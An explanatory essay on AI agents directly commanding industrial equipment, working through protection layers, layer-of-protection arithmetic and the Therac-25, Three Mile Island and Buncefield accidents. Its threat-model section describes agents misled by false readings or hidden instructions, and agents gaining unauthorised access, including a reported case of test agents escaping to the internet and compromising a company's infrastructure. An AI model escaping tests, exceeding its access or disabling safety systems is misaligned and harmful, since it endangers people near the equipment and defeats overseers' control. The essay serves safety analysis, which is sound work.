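# AI agents in direct control of machines: what human checkpoints do for catastrophic risk

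## Controllers, safety systems and the people between a decision and a machine

Operational technology is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, such as waterworks pumps, power grid breakers, chemical plant valves and factory robots. Automatic controllers have run this equipment from moment to moment for decades, while people choose the targets, watch the results, repair what breaks and step in when something goes wrong. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, can do some of this human work, and some companies now let agents send commands to equipment with nobody in between. How much this adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on what the people in between were preventing. A human checkpoint is any point at which a person must act, approve, notice or decline before harm can follow.

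### From a decision to a moving valve

In a chemical plant, for example, steam might keep a closed vessel hot. A supervisory program, which oversees the whole unit, calculates that the vessel should run five degrees hotter and sends a new set point, or target value, to a controller. The controller is an industrial computer that reads sensors and commands actuators, the devices that turn signals into physical action, in a repeating cycle. It compares the measured temperature with the set point, calculates how far the steam valve should open, and sends the result to the actuator, a motor on the valve's stem. Steam flows, the vessel warms, a sensor registers the change, and the next cycle starts from the new reading. An operator in the control room sees the same readings on a screen and can change the set point by hand.

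A typical plant contains many control loops, some nested inside others, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). Where equipment is far apart, as on a pipeline or a grid, a control centre collects data from the field sites at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and local devices can act on their own programming in the meantime.

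Even now, nobody approves individual valve movements, and often nobody could. Stouffer and colleagues note that people may be unable to meet the speed and consistency that some processes need, though they also call human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations. People usually make the higher-level decisions, such as the set point, the mode of operation and the program inside the controller. An agent can be involved at any of these levels. It might recommend a set point for an operator to type in, write the set point itself, or command the actuators directly, in which case the valve may move before anyone could react.

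The operator's screen is a weaker check than it looks, because it often depends on the same sensors and network as the controller. Stouffer and colleagues list inaccurate information sent to operators among the incidents a plant may face, either to hide unauthorised changes or to provoke the wrong response. An operator who sees the equipment only through that screen has little chance of noticing that the screen is wrong.

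### The layers around the vessel

Suppose the steam valve sticks open and the pressure climbs. The plant has several barriers against a burst vessel, and engineers call each one a protection layer. First, as part of normal control, the controller signals the valve to close. If the pressure reaches a preset level, an alarm sounds and an operator can try to cut off the steam another way. If the pressure keeps rising, the safety instrumented system acts. This set of sensors, logic and final devices is separate from normal control and brings the plant to a safe state, a condition (often shutdown) in which the hazard is not growing. If the pressure still rises, it forces open a relief valve, which vents the vessel. Finally, containment, such as a wall around the vessel, limits the harm from whatever escapes.

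After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the Process Safety Leadership Group, drawn from industry, trade unions and the regulators, set out tests for whether a safety device counts as a layer of protection. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) requires a layer to be effective against the accident in question, independent of the other layers and of the initial fault, and open to audit. An effective layer must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A level alarm alone is not effective, because someone must still respond to it and a valve or pump must still work. Containment is effective against only some accidents. The wall around a petrol tank can keep fuel out of a river, but it cannot stop a cloud of vapour from forming and exploding.

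A safety layer is independent if it still works regardless of what caused the accident or disabled another layer. Engineers used to achieve this by keeping safety systems physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system. Stouffer and colleagues explain that some modern products combine the two so that the safety system can pass information to the control system. A combined product must still meet the safety standard, but it connects systems that were once separate. An agent in charge of normal control would need such a connection to reach the safety system.

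An independent protection layer (IPL) that depends on a person works only if that person has enough time to respond. Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous fault and the harmful event if nothing intervenes. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) advise giving the operator at most half of that time, but more than ten minutes for troubleshooting out in the plant or more than five for troubleshooting from the control room alone.

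In one example from the Process Safety Leadership Group, a fuel tank takes in up to 1,100 cubic metres an hour, which raises its level by 2.43 metres an hour. The company timed its emergency drills and adopted a conservative ten minutes for stopping the flow, so the last alarm has to sound 0.4 metres below the overfill level. But where pressure can double in seconds, no alarm setting will give a person ten minutes, and the automatic layers must prevent the accident on their own.

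### Six things that people do

Alarm response is the human task that safety engineers usually count as a layer. People do more than that in this chain.

A supervisor who must approve a new set point before it reaches the controller can catch an error before any protection layer has to respond to it. The value of this check depends on what the supervisor can see. The Process Safety Leadership Group tied the credit for any cross-check to what the person checks and how independent the check is, and warned about operators who come to rely on software aids to know when to act. Someone who approves an agent's command based on the agent's own explanation is in a similar position.

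Operators monitor the plant on screens and in person, where a knowledgeable person can smell petrol before any instrument detects it. Too many alarms make them less effective at this. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists nuisance alarms and alarm floods, in which many alarms arrive at once, among the problems that affect how operators respond.

Stouffer and colleagues say a plant should be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators are more involved, and then to manual operation with no automation. This requires working hand controls and staff who remember how to use them.

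Some of their work requires them to be on site, such as closing a hand valve, replacing a sensor or visiting a remote substation. Requiring someone on site can also be a deliberate safeguard. Controllers and safety systems may have a physical key switch, and Stouffer and colleagues recommend leaving it in the "Run" position except while staff are actively programming the device. Remote software cannot turn the key, although a robot on site might. Sending people can be dangerous, since staff investigating a leak may be standing in the vapour cloud when it ignites.

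People also supply scarce expertise. Predicting what a command will do to a particular process often takes a control engineer and a specialist in that process working together. An intruder without such knowledge is more likely to shut a plant down than to blow it up, so the scarcity has given some protection. A capable agent could weaken that protection by giving intruders the missing knowledge, but it could equally help a small utility that has no specialist to call.

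The people between a decision and a machine also refuse instructions. A technician can decline to bypass a safety system, and an operator can shut down a unit that management wants to keep running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, argues that stopping is an institutional practice and that a button is only one part of it. Someone must also have the authority to stop the system, evidence that justifies doing so, and knowledge that others treat as counting. A working button doesn't help if nobody presses it. In February 2026 a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked stop button, and he later died.

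Perez also had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, physical harms and incidents with agentic systems mostly involved a lack of technical capacity to stop, and less often a lack of legal authority. The exact share depends on which incidents people report, but the finding fits machinery reasonably well, because an operator with the right to refuse still needs a means of cutting the agent off.

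### Three threats, and what counts as catastrophic

In the simplest threat, the plant's owner has authorised the agent to control the plant, but the agent misreads the state of the vessel and sends a bad command. The protection layers are all still in place, and both approval and alarm response can help.

In the next case, an attacker misleads an authorised agent or takes it over, for instance by feeding it false readings or hiding instructions in material it reads. Access controls let the agent's commands through because they still come from an account that is allowed to send them. An approver may catch a bad command, but only if they know the process well enough to see that the command makes no sense and have a source of information that the attacker has not tampered with.

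The remaining threat is an agent that gains access without authorisation, either on someone's instructions or on its own. Agents have already broken into computers on their own. In July 2026, by Perez's account, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke out to the open internet, and some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved no machinery. An approval requirement can't stop an agent that never asks for approval, so protection depends on separation between networks, on key switches, and on people who can notice an intrusion and operate without the affected computers.

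Most accidents of these kinds would be small. A reasonable minimum for "catastrophic" is fifty deaths in a single event, the threshold that Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses in its criterion for risk to society. The regulator considers the risk of such an event intolerable if its estimated frequency for a whole industrial site exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The deaths need not occur on the site. A long loss of power or water could kill as many people, as could one fault shared by many sites.

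Environmental harm has its own scale, which the Process Safety Leadership Group took from pollution-control guidance. The top category, also called catastrophic, includes a major airborne release with serious off-site effects. Such an event is unacceptable if its expected frequency is more than once in 10,000 years, and acceptable if it is less than once in a million years.

### Putting a number on the layers

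Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is the chemical industry's usual way of checking a design against limits like these. Several companies developed it separately in the 1990s, and the first textbook, written principally by Bridges and Dowell, appeared in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) think engineers have probably carried out several million such analyses. The method is meant to give an answer only to the nearest power of ten.

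The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when it is needed. In the notation of Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*:

*w*<sub>HE</sub> = *w*<sub>IE</sub> × *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>

Here *w*<sub>HE</sub> is the yearly frequency of the hazardous event, *w*<sub>IE</sub> is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, and each *p* is the probability that one layer fails. If *w*<sub>HE</sub> is higher than the tolerable frequency, the gap between them determines how reliable an additional safety function would have to be.

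The following figures for the steam-heated vessel are illustrative but realistic in size. An initiating event at 0.1 a year means that normal control fails once in ten years. That is close to the lowest rate the Process Safety Leadership Group lets analysts claim for an ordinary control system, which is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year. The relief valve's 0.01 comes from Bridges and colleagues, who give it for a single valve in good order.

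| Illustrative case | Initiating events a year | Operator | Safety system | Relief valve | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator responds to alarms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| No operator | 0.1 | none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| No operator, and the agent causes ten times as many demands | 1 | none | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| As above, and the agent can disable the safety system | 1 | none | disabled | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

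Removing the operator multiplies the risk by ten, and letting the agent reach the safety system multiplies it by a hundred. On the environmental scale, the risk in the first row is at the edge of the acceptable range, the risk in the third is at the threshold of the unacceptable range, and the risk in the fourth is a hundred times that threshold. If the accident could kill fifty people, the risk in the fourth row would be fifty times the regulator's limit for the entire site.

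If the agent ran the process so smoothly that initiating events became ten times rarer, the vessel would be just as safe without the operator as it was before. Nobody can rule that out in advance, but analysts are prone to misjudge how often initiating events occur. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, which examined studies of fuel tanks after Buncefield, found incomplete lists of initiating events, which may have led the studies to underestimate how often the layers would face a demand. A new agent adds causes of failure for which no plant has a record.

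The last row depends entirely on the relief valve, and that figure is unreliable too. Maintenance staff use block valves to isolate the relief valve from the vessel, and somebody has to reopen them afterwards. Bridges and colleagues report that companies that checked found block valves wrongly closed about 1 to 4% of the time, despite tags certifying them open. The committee behind a later guidebook therefore set the relief valve's failure probability at 0.1 unless the site can prove better control. With that value, the last row becomes one accident in ten years. An interlock, which prevents or stops an action unless a stated condition holds, can restore the lower failure probability. One kind uses captive keys so that staff cannot start the plant until the block valves are open.

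### What earns an operator the 0.1

A failure probability of 0.1 means that the operator responds correctly at least nine times in ten. This is the credit usually given for an alarm response. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* treats it as one unit of credit, and its assessment tool does not cover claims of two units. The Process Safety Leadership Group also limits the benefit to a factor of ten when the alarm comes through the ordinary control system.

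In their paper on human response, Bridges and colleagues accept 0.1 on expert judgement alone only under these conditions:

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act
- explicit criteria and instructions exist for the response
- the response does not involve several people
- the operator gets feedback on whether the action is working

The operator must also be independent of the cause. The method gives no credit for the chance to correct an event to someone whose mistake started it, because the fatigue or confusion behind the mistake may persist. It counts a whole work team only once in a scenario, so a second person checking on the same shift adds no credit. It also gives no credit for handling a novel fault that the operator must work out from scratch, although people do sometimes solve such faults and that ability is a large part of the case for keeping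 human operators.

The evidence for the 0.1 failure probability is thin for such a widely used figure. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. No operator failed in 98 tests of twelve alarms, and average response times were about two to seven minutes, where 10 to 30 minutes were allowed. But the testers handed each operator a card announcing the alarm, so the drills did not measure whether anyone would notice a real one. No alarm had more than twelve tests, and some had five. An operator who fails one time in ten would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time. Most companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with have no programme for testing human response.

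Bridges and colleagues offer a formula for sites that have no drill data. It multiplies a best-case error rate of 0.0008 by factors for conditions such as fatigue, poor procedures and confusing displays. Another factor, for practice, is close to (250/*n*)<sup>0.6</sup>, where *n* is the number of times a year that the operator handles this alarm, in drills or real events. If everything else is ideal, the failure probability is about 0.005 for an operator who practises monthly, 0.02 for one who practises yearly, and 0.06 for one who practises every five years. A single fivefold penalty, such as the one for a twelve-hour day, raises the figure for yearly practice above 0.1, at which point the method allows no credit for the operator's response.

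Practice may be the most important factor for plants that bring in agents. An agent that handles routine upsets also deprives the operator of experience with them. Unless the plant replaces that experience with drills, the operator it keeps as a backup gets worse at the job every year, while the 0.1 in the safety analysis stays the same.

### Failures that are neither independent nor random

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities together is correct only if the layers fail independently. In general, the chance that two layers both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails given that the first has. If two independent layers each fail once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from something that disables both, such as a shared power supply, both fail together about once in 1,000. Engineers call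 this common-cause failure. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA cannot be used on layers that are not independent, and recommend fault trees and event trees, which can trace dependencies between events.

Ordinary human error already makes the assumption doubtful. The same paper criticizes the standards for safety instrumented systems for counting only the instruments and leaving out staff who forget to take the system out of bypass or miscalibrate several sensors in the same way. On the industry's four-level scale of reliability, such errors can turn a nominal level 3 into an actual level 1, a roughly hundredfold drop.

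If an attacker disables the first layer on purpose, the failure of the second is no longer independent, and the second probability in the product can approach one. Langner (2017), a specialist in control system security, argues that an attacker will logically manipulate several components together to break the assumptions behind a safety design. Stouffer and colleagues also caution that redundant equipment may not be enough against a malicious attack.

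A probability of failure on demand is an average over time, so it can understate the risk from an actor who chooses when to act, even one who cannot reach any protection layer. If a safety function is out of service for three and a half days a year and works perfectly the rest of the time, its failure probability is about 0.01 against a fault that occurs at random, but 1 against a fault timed by someone who knows the maintenance schedule. The same problem can arise without malice. If an agent errs mainly during start-ups, and staff also bypass protections mainly during start-ups, its errors will tend to happen while protections are bypassed.

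*A Modified Layer of Protection Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2019) tries to repair the method by identifying the mathematical assumptions that attacks violate and adding the probability of an attack to the formula. That probability is hard to estimate because an adversary who has not yet attacked has no record comparable to a valve's failure history. More practically, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists access security and management of change, along with independence, among the core attributes of a protection layer, so an audit should cover who can alter a layer as well as whether it works.

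For an agent, a cautious analyst can go further and assign a failure probability of 1 to every layer the agent's commands could reach, directly or through a system it controls. The table's last row does this for the safety system. The vessel's remaining protections are a relief valve that takes no commands and the person who goes out to check that the block valves are open.

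## Three accidents without an attacker: Therac-25, Three Mile Island and Buncefield

A safety analysis can give full credit to a barrier that does not work, such as a relief valve behind a closed block valve. Three well-documented accidents, none involving an attacker or AI, show how this happens and what the people nearby could do. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling that would have saved the reactor's core. In 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed for more than twenty minutes before the vapour exploded.

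### Software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that fired a beam of electrons to destroy tumours. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had a commercial version ready in late 1982, and eleven went into use in Canada and the United States. For shallow tumours, the machine used the electrons directly, with magnets to spread the beam. For deeper ones, it sent a beam with about 100 times the current into a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened them out and absorbed most of them. A turntable carried the equipment for both kinds of treatment. The turntable also had a position with a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, in which the beam should never come on. The main danger was a powerful beam firing while the turntable was in the wrong position.

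Earlier machines used hardware to prevent this. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL and a French partner made the Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to accelerators that hospitals had already used without one. The computer made the machines more convenient, and the original interlocks stayed in place. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start, chose not to duplicate all the hardware protections, and relied on software to check the turntable.

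AECL had little evidence that that software was safe. One programmer wrote it over several years, reusing routines from the older machines and documenting very little. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but under questioning said he meant 2,700 hours of use. The company's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had already reduced them. The analysts gave no justification for their estimates that the computer would select the wrong energy with probability 10<sup>−11</sup> and the wrong mode with probability 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>.

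The Therac-20 contained one of the same faults, but its interlocks had masked it. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class arrived, and then the problem disappeared for months. After the first deaths on the Therac-25, the physicist Frank Borger worked out that new students were editing the settings in unusual ways, and that some of their sequences triggered the bug that had killed patients on the Therac-25. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the protective circuits kept the beam off.

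Until then, nobody had treated the blown fuses as evidence about the software. The routines seemed to have a good safety record, but that record was the result of the software and the interlocks working together. Similarly, if an AI agent runs a plant for a year without an accident, that is weak evidence about how it would behave without the plant's limits, unless someone has counted how often those limits blocked it.

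### One key to continue

The operator of a Therac-25 sat at a terminal outside a shielded treatment room. The machine stopped often. A serious fault put it into "suspend", which required a complete reset, but after a supposedly minor fault it went into "pause", and the operator could resume by pressing P, for "proceed", up to five times before a reset was required. Many error messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported around 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages because most did not concern patient safety. Her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she believed an overdose was virtually impossible.

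On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key through the rest of the form, all within about eight seconds. The machine was still setting its magnets, and the software missed part of the change, leaving the machine set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. The screen showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam was ready.

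The operator turned the beam on, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The screen showed a pause and a delivered dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. This suggested that the patient had received almost nothing, so she pressed P to proceed.

In fact the patient had already received a massive overdose. The radiation detectors read low because the dose had saturated them. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, when his prescription was for 180. He felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second beam hit him. The audio monitor was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so the operator learned that something was wrong only when the patient pounded on the door. He died five months later.

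Three weeks after that accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and this time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and went in without pressing P. He died on 1 May. Because the intercom worked, he probably avoided a second dose, but no human check after the beam came on could have prevented the first. The machine took about 0.3 seconds to cut off the beam, which was too long.

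The other overdoses took place in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985; in Hamilton, Ontario, that July; and in Yakima, Washington, in December 1985 and January 1987. The woman in Marietta lost a breast and the use of an arm. In Hamilton the operator tried five times, and the screen read "no dose" after every attempt. An AECL technician later estimated the total dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Three of the six patients died from the overdose or related complications, though the last of them already had terminal cancer.

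### Warnings that did not reach the machine

Lessons from the first overdoses could have prevented the later ones. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a small switch on the turntable, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. The company modified the switch and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that winter, the staff considered a heating pad and chemotherapy as possible causes but ruled out an overdose, partly because of AECL's figure.

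In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one in November, and also asked that dose faults end the treatment, so that operators could not resume it by pressing a single key. AECL did not fit the device, and reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. The two fatal overdoses in Texas followed in the spring of 1986.

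Fritz Hager, the physicist at the hospital in Tyler, found the cause by working with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until he told them to type quickly. Layer of protection analysis gives people no credit for handling novel faults like this one. Hager did solve it, but only after the machine had harmed two of the hospital's patients.

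As a temporary remedy, AECL sent hospitals a letter asking them to remove the cap from the cursor key and disable the contacts underneath, for example with electrical tape. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. In January 1987 a different bug caused the second overdose in Yakima. The software skipped its check of the turntable on every 256th pass through one routine, and the operator happened to press a button during one of those passes. The patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

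By then the FDA had concluded that software alone could not be trusted to keep the machine safe. The final correction plan, in July 1987, added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse and an independent sensor that shows the turntable's position. It also removed the option of resuming treatment with a single keypress after a dose fault. The circuit works whatever the software has done wrong, including undiscovered errors. Leveson and Turner stress that fixing the bugs one at a time had never made the machine safe.

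Coding errors like these are an unusual cause of accidents. Leveson (2017) writes in the retrospective *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers asked for but they asked for the wrong thing. An interlock also helps in those cases, as long as the condition that triggers it is correct. Yet Leveson found that designers of medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons were still often replacing hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups.

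### Turning down the emergency cooling

Three Mile Island is the main counterexample to the view that a person in the loop adds safety. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure and has a relief valve at the top. On 28 March 1979 the valve opened as it should when the pressure rose, then failed to close, so the reactor began to lose its cooling water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, described what happened next in its findings.

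A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators had no direct indication of whether the valve was open or closed, and they took the light to mean that it had closed.

The emergency pumps started automatically and pushed water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute, or about 3,800 litres. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and the operators had learned to keep it within limits. They feared the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would have made the pressure hard to control. So they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. In fact the reactor was short of water. For long periods much of the core was uncovered, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would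 not have been damaged, despite the stuck valve.

The operators at Three Mile Island had enough time, but they lacked usable information and a procedure that fitted the situation. The leak lasted more than two hours, many times the 15 minutes that safety engineers ask for before they count an operator's response as a safeguard. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not include the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve on the same line.

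Others had identified the problem before the accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. There too, the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the block valve was closed after about 20 minutes, so no serious harm followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another utility also identified the danger. None of these warnings reached the plants as an instruction to operators.

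A federal risk study published in 1974 had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks that licensing focused on, and that they could have the same consequences. By the study's figures, the United States, with more than 400 reactor-years of operation behind it, should have expected an accident like this one.

The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time. The containment building and the reactor's sealed cooling loop held most of the dangerous material. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 7.5 million stayed in the loop. Radioactive gases escaped in much larger amounts, between 2.4 million and 13 million curies, mostly through a neighbouring building. Hydrogen from the overheated core burned or exploded inside the containment building and raised the pressure there by 28 pounds per square inch, but the building held. The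 reactor never ran again. The Commission had estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair it, and more if they could not.

### When a person makes a barrier weaker

Operators who can switch off a safety system can increase the risk as well as reduce it. If a safety system fails on one demand in 100, and operators wrongly turn it off on one demand in 20, it will not work on about six demands in 100. The usual calculation leaves this out because it treats an operator as an extra barrier, which can only reduce the risk or leave it unchanged.

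Defenders of human control can fairly reply that the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading information. The Commission attributed the accident to a mixture of human, institutional and mechanical failures, and criticised the training, the procedures and the control room. A light connected to the valve's actual position might have prevented it. If so, the value of a human checkpoint depends on training, procedures and controls that the company running the plant has to provide and maintain, and without them a human checkpoint may be worse than none.

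A computer would not necessarily have done better. A program that compared all the readings could have detected that the pressure was falling while the pressuriser level rose, a combination engineers had already linked to this kind of leak. But an AI agent that relied on the same light and had a target for the water level would have had the same reason as the operator to cut the flow. Both would need an interlock that keeps the pumps running until independent measurements show that the core has enough water.

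The accident also shows that a stop button does not make every machine safe. Many machines, including a radiotherapy beam, are safe once they stop, but a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs working pumps to stay safe. A person must be able to cut off a misbehaving agent in such a plant without also cutting off the cooling.

### A tank that appeared to stop filling

At Buncefield the people in the control room had no reason to think that they needed to intervene. The depot stored fuel for London and the south-east of England, and the oil company Total ran the part where the accident began, on behalf of a joint venture with Chevron. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), a joint account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, gives these times for the night of 10 to 11 December 2005:

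| Time | What happened at Tank 912 |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | A delivery of unleaded petrol begins to arrive by pipeline |
| 03:05 | The gauge sticks, and the level on the screen stops rising |
| 05:37 | Petrol begins to spill from vents in the roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost at once |

More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across, which reached a car park on the neighbouring industrial estate. The explosion injured more than 40 people and killed nobody. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and lasted five days, and fuel and firefighting chemicals seeped into the chalk that supplies local drinking water. The explosion happened early on a Sunday morning, and the Competent Authority notes that the harm to people might have been greater at a busier time.

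The tank had three high-level alarms, set at successively higher levels. All three depended on the same gauge, so they amounted to one barrier. When the gauge stuck, the recorded level stayed below every alarm setting, and none of the alarms could sound.

The supervisors had come to rely on the alarms to tell them when to act. Their single screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. From 03:05 they had more than two and a half hours to prevent the overflow, but no signal that time was running out. Comparing the level reading with the amount of fuel coming in would have exposed the fault, but another company controlled this pipeline from elsewhere, and the supervisors could not see its flow rate. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.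 There is also evidence that they were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

They worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, and overtime sometimes brought their total to 84 hours in seven days. Some kept a small alarm clock in the control room and sometimes used it as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. Unlike the three official alarms, the clock did not depend on the gauge.

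The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes the maintenance contractor came out. Nobody established why it kept sticking. The staff did not use the electronic defect log consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. Freeing the gauge each time kept the depot running and hid how unreliable the gauge had become.

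After the tank overflowed, tanker drivers and members of the public saw the white cloud and alerted employees. But the 24 minutes before the explosion were of little use because employees had no quick way to stop the flow. A red emergency stop button on the control screen was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that. To stop this pipeline, they had to telephone another terminal or go to a manual call point on the neighbouring site. The employee who pressed the fire alarm also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

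### The switch and its padlock

Tank 912 had one more barrier, a high-level switch that worked independently of the gauge. It should have sounded an alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. In normal use, the tank's floating lid would rise until it lifted a weight hanging from the switch, which would trigger the shutdown.

Staff could test the alarm circuit without overfilling the tank by raising a lever on the switch, which simulated the arrival of the lid and triggered the circuit. Afterwards they had to return the lever to a horizontal position, where a padlock held it. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and testers lowered the lever to check that function. On a tank that needed a high-level alarm, a lowered lever disabled the switch.

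TAV had not made this clear to Motherwell Control Systems, the company that installed and maintained the switch. Motherwell's staff appear to have thought that the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it in July 2004. Nobody at the depot knew that the padlock mattered. After the switch passed a periodic test, its lever could be left in the lower position, or drop into it by itself, and the switch would then not work.

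The depot relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. The Competent Authority criticised managers for failing to consider these two main protections together. In 2004, managers had kept Tank 912 in use for about three months knowing that its previous switch was broken. Another busy petrol tank had operated for at least nine months without a high-level switch.

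After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from moving below the horizontal. The pin protects the tank even if the next installer also misunderstands the padlock. The courts convicted five companies, including Motherwell, which was fined £1,000. HSE's *Buncefield response* puts the five companies' combined fines and costs at almost £10 million.

### Barriers on paper and barriers that someone has tested

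Independent auditors had visited the depot before the explosion, but the Competent Authority found that their audits concentrated on whether a management system was in place and did not check whether anyone used it or whether it worked. A safety report can have the same weakness. This depot's report said the site complied with industry codes, which required the walls and floors around the tanks to be watertight and fire resistant. Three of these enclosures had joints without the seals they needed, and staff had seen some joints leak. In the fire, the sealant burned away and let fuel and firefighting water escape. A contractor had written the safety report, and the joint venture's board never scrutinised it.

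It would have been easy to discover that some of the barriers were missing. A single test press of the emergency stop button would have shown that it did nothing. At Three Mile Island, the charcoal filters that should have captured radioactive iodine were already partly used up. Regulators had waived the required test for one set of filters and had no test requirement for the other.

Engineers call a periodic check for hidden faults a proof test. A safety device may sit idle for years, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until the emergency. If hidden faults arise at a rate of *λ* a year, and staff test the device and repair it every *T* years, then a standard approximation for its average probability of failure on demand is:

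*p* ≈ *λT* / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests. With one hidden fault every 50 years, a yearly test gives a probability of 0.01, and a test every five years gives 0.05.

The formula assumes the test leaves the device working. Suppose staff leave it disabled after one test in ten and nobody notices until the next test. The device is out of action a tenth of the time, and its failure probability with yearly tests rises from 0.01 to about 0.11. Monthly testing would barely help, since each test is another chance to make the same mistake. At Buncefield, the people doing the tests did not know what the padlock was for, so they probably left the device disabled much more often than one time in ten. A sound proof test therefore covers the whole chain, from the sensor to the valve that has to close, and ends by checking that the device is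 back in service. Where possible, the design should make it impossible to leave the device disabled, as TAV's pin later did.

Testing can miss dangerous faults in software that serves as a safety barrier. Ed Miller, an FDA official quoted by Leveson and Turner, pointed out that the Therac-25 machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident. The overdoses in Tyler and the last one in Yakima happened only when an operator acted within a narrow window of time, which ordinary testing was unlikely to hit. Even after the FDA's extensive review, Miller would not say that every dangerous software fault had been found. He was confident only that the new hardware and software safety features would prevent catastrophic results from the remaining faults.

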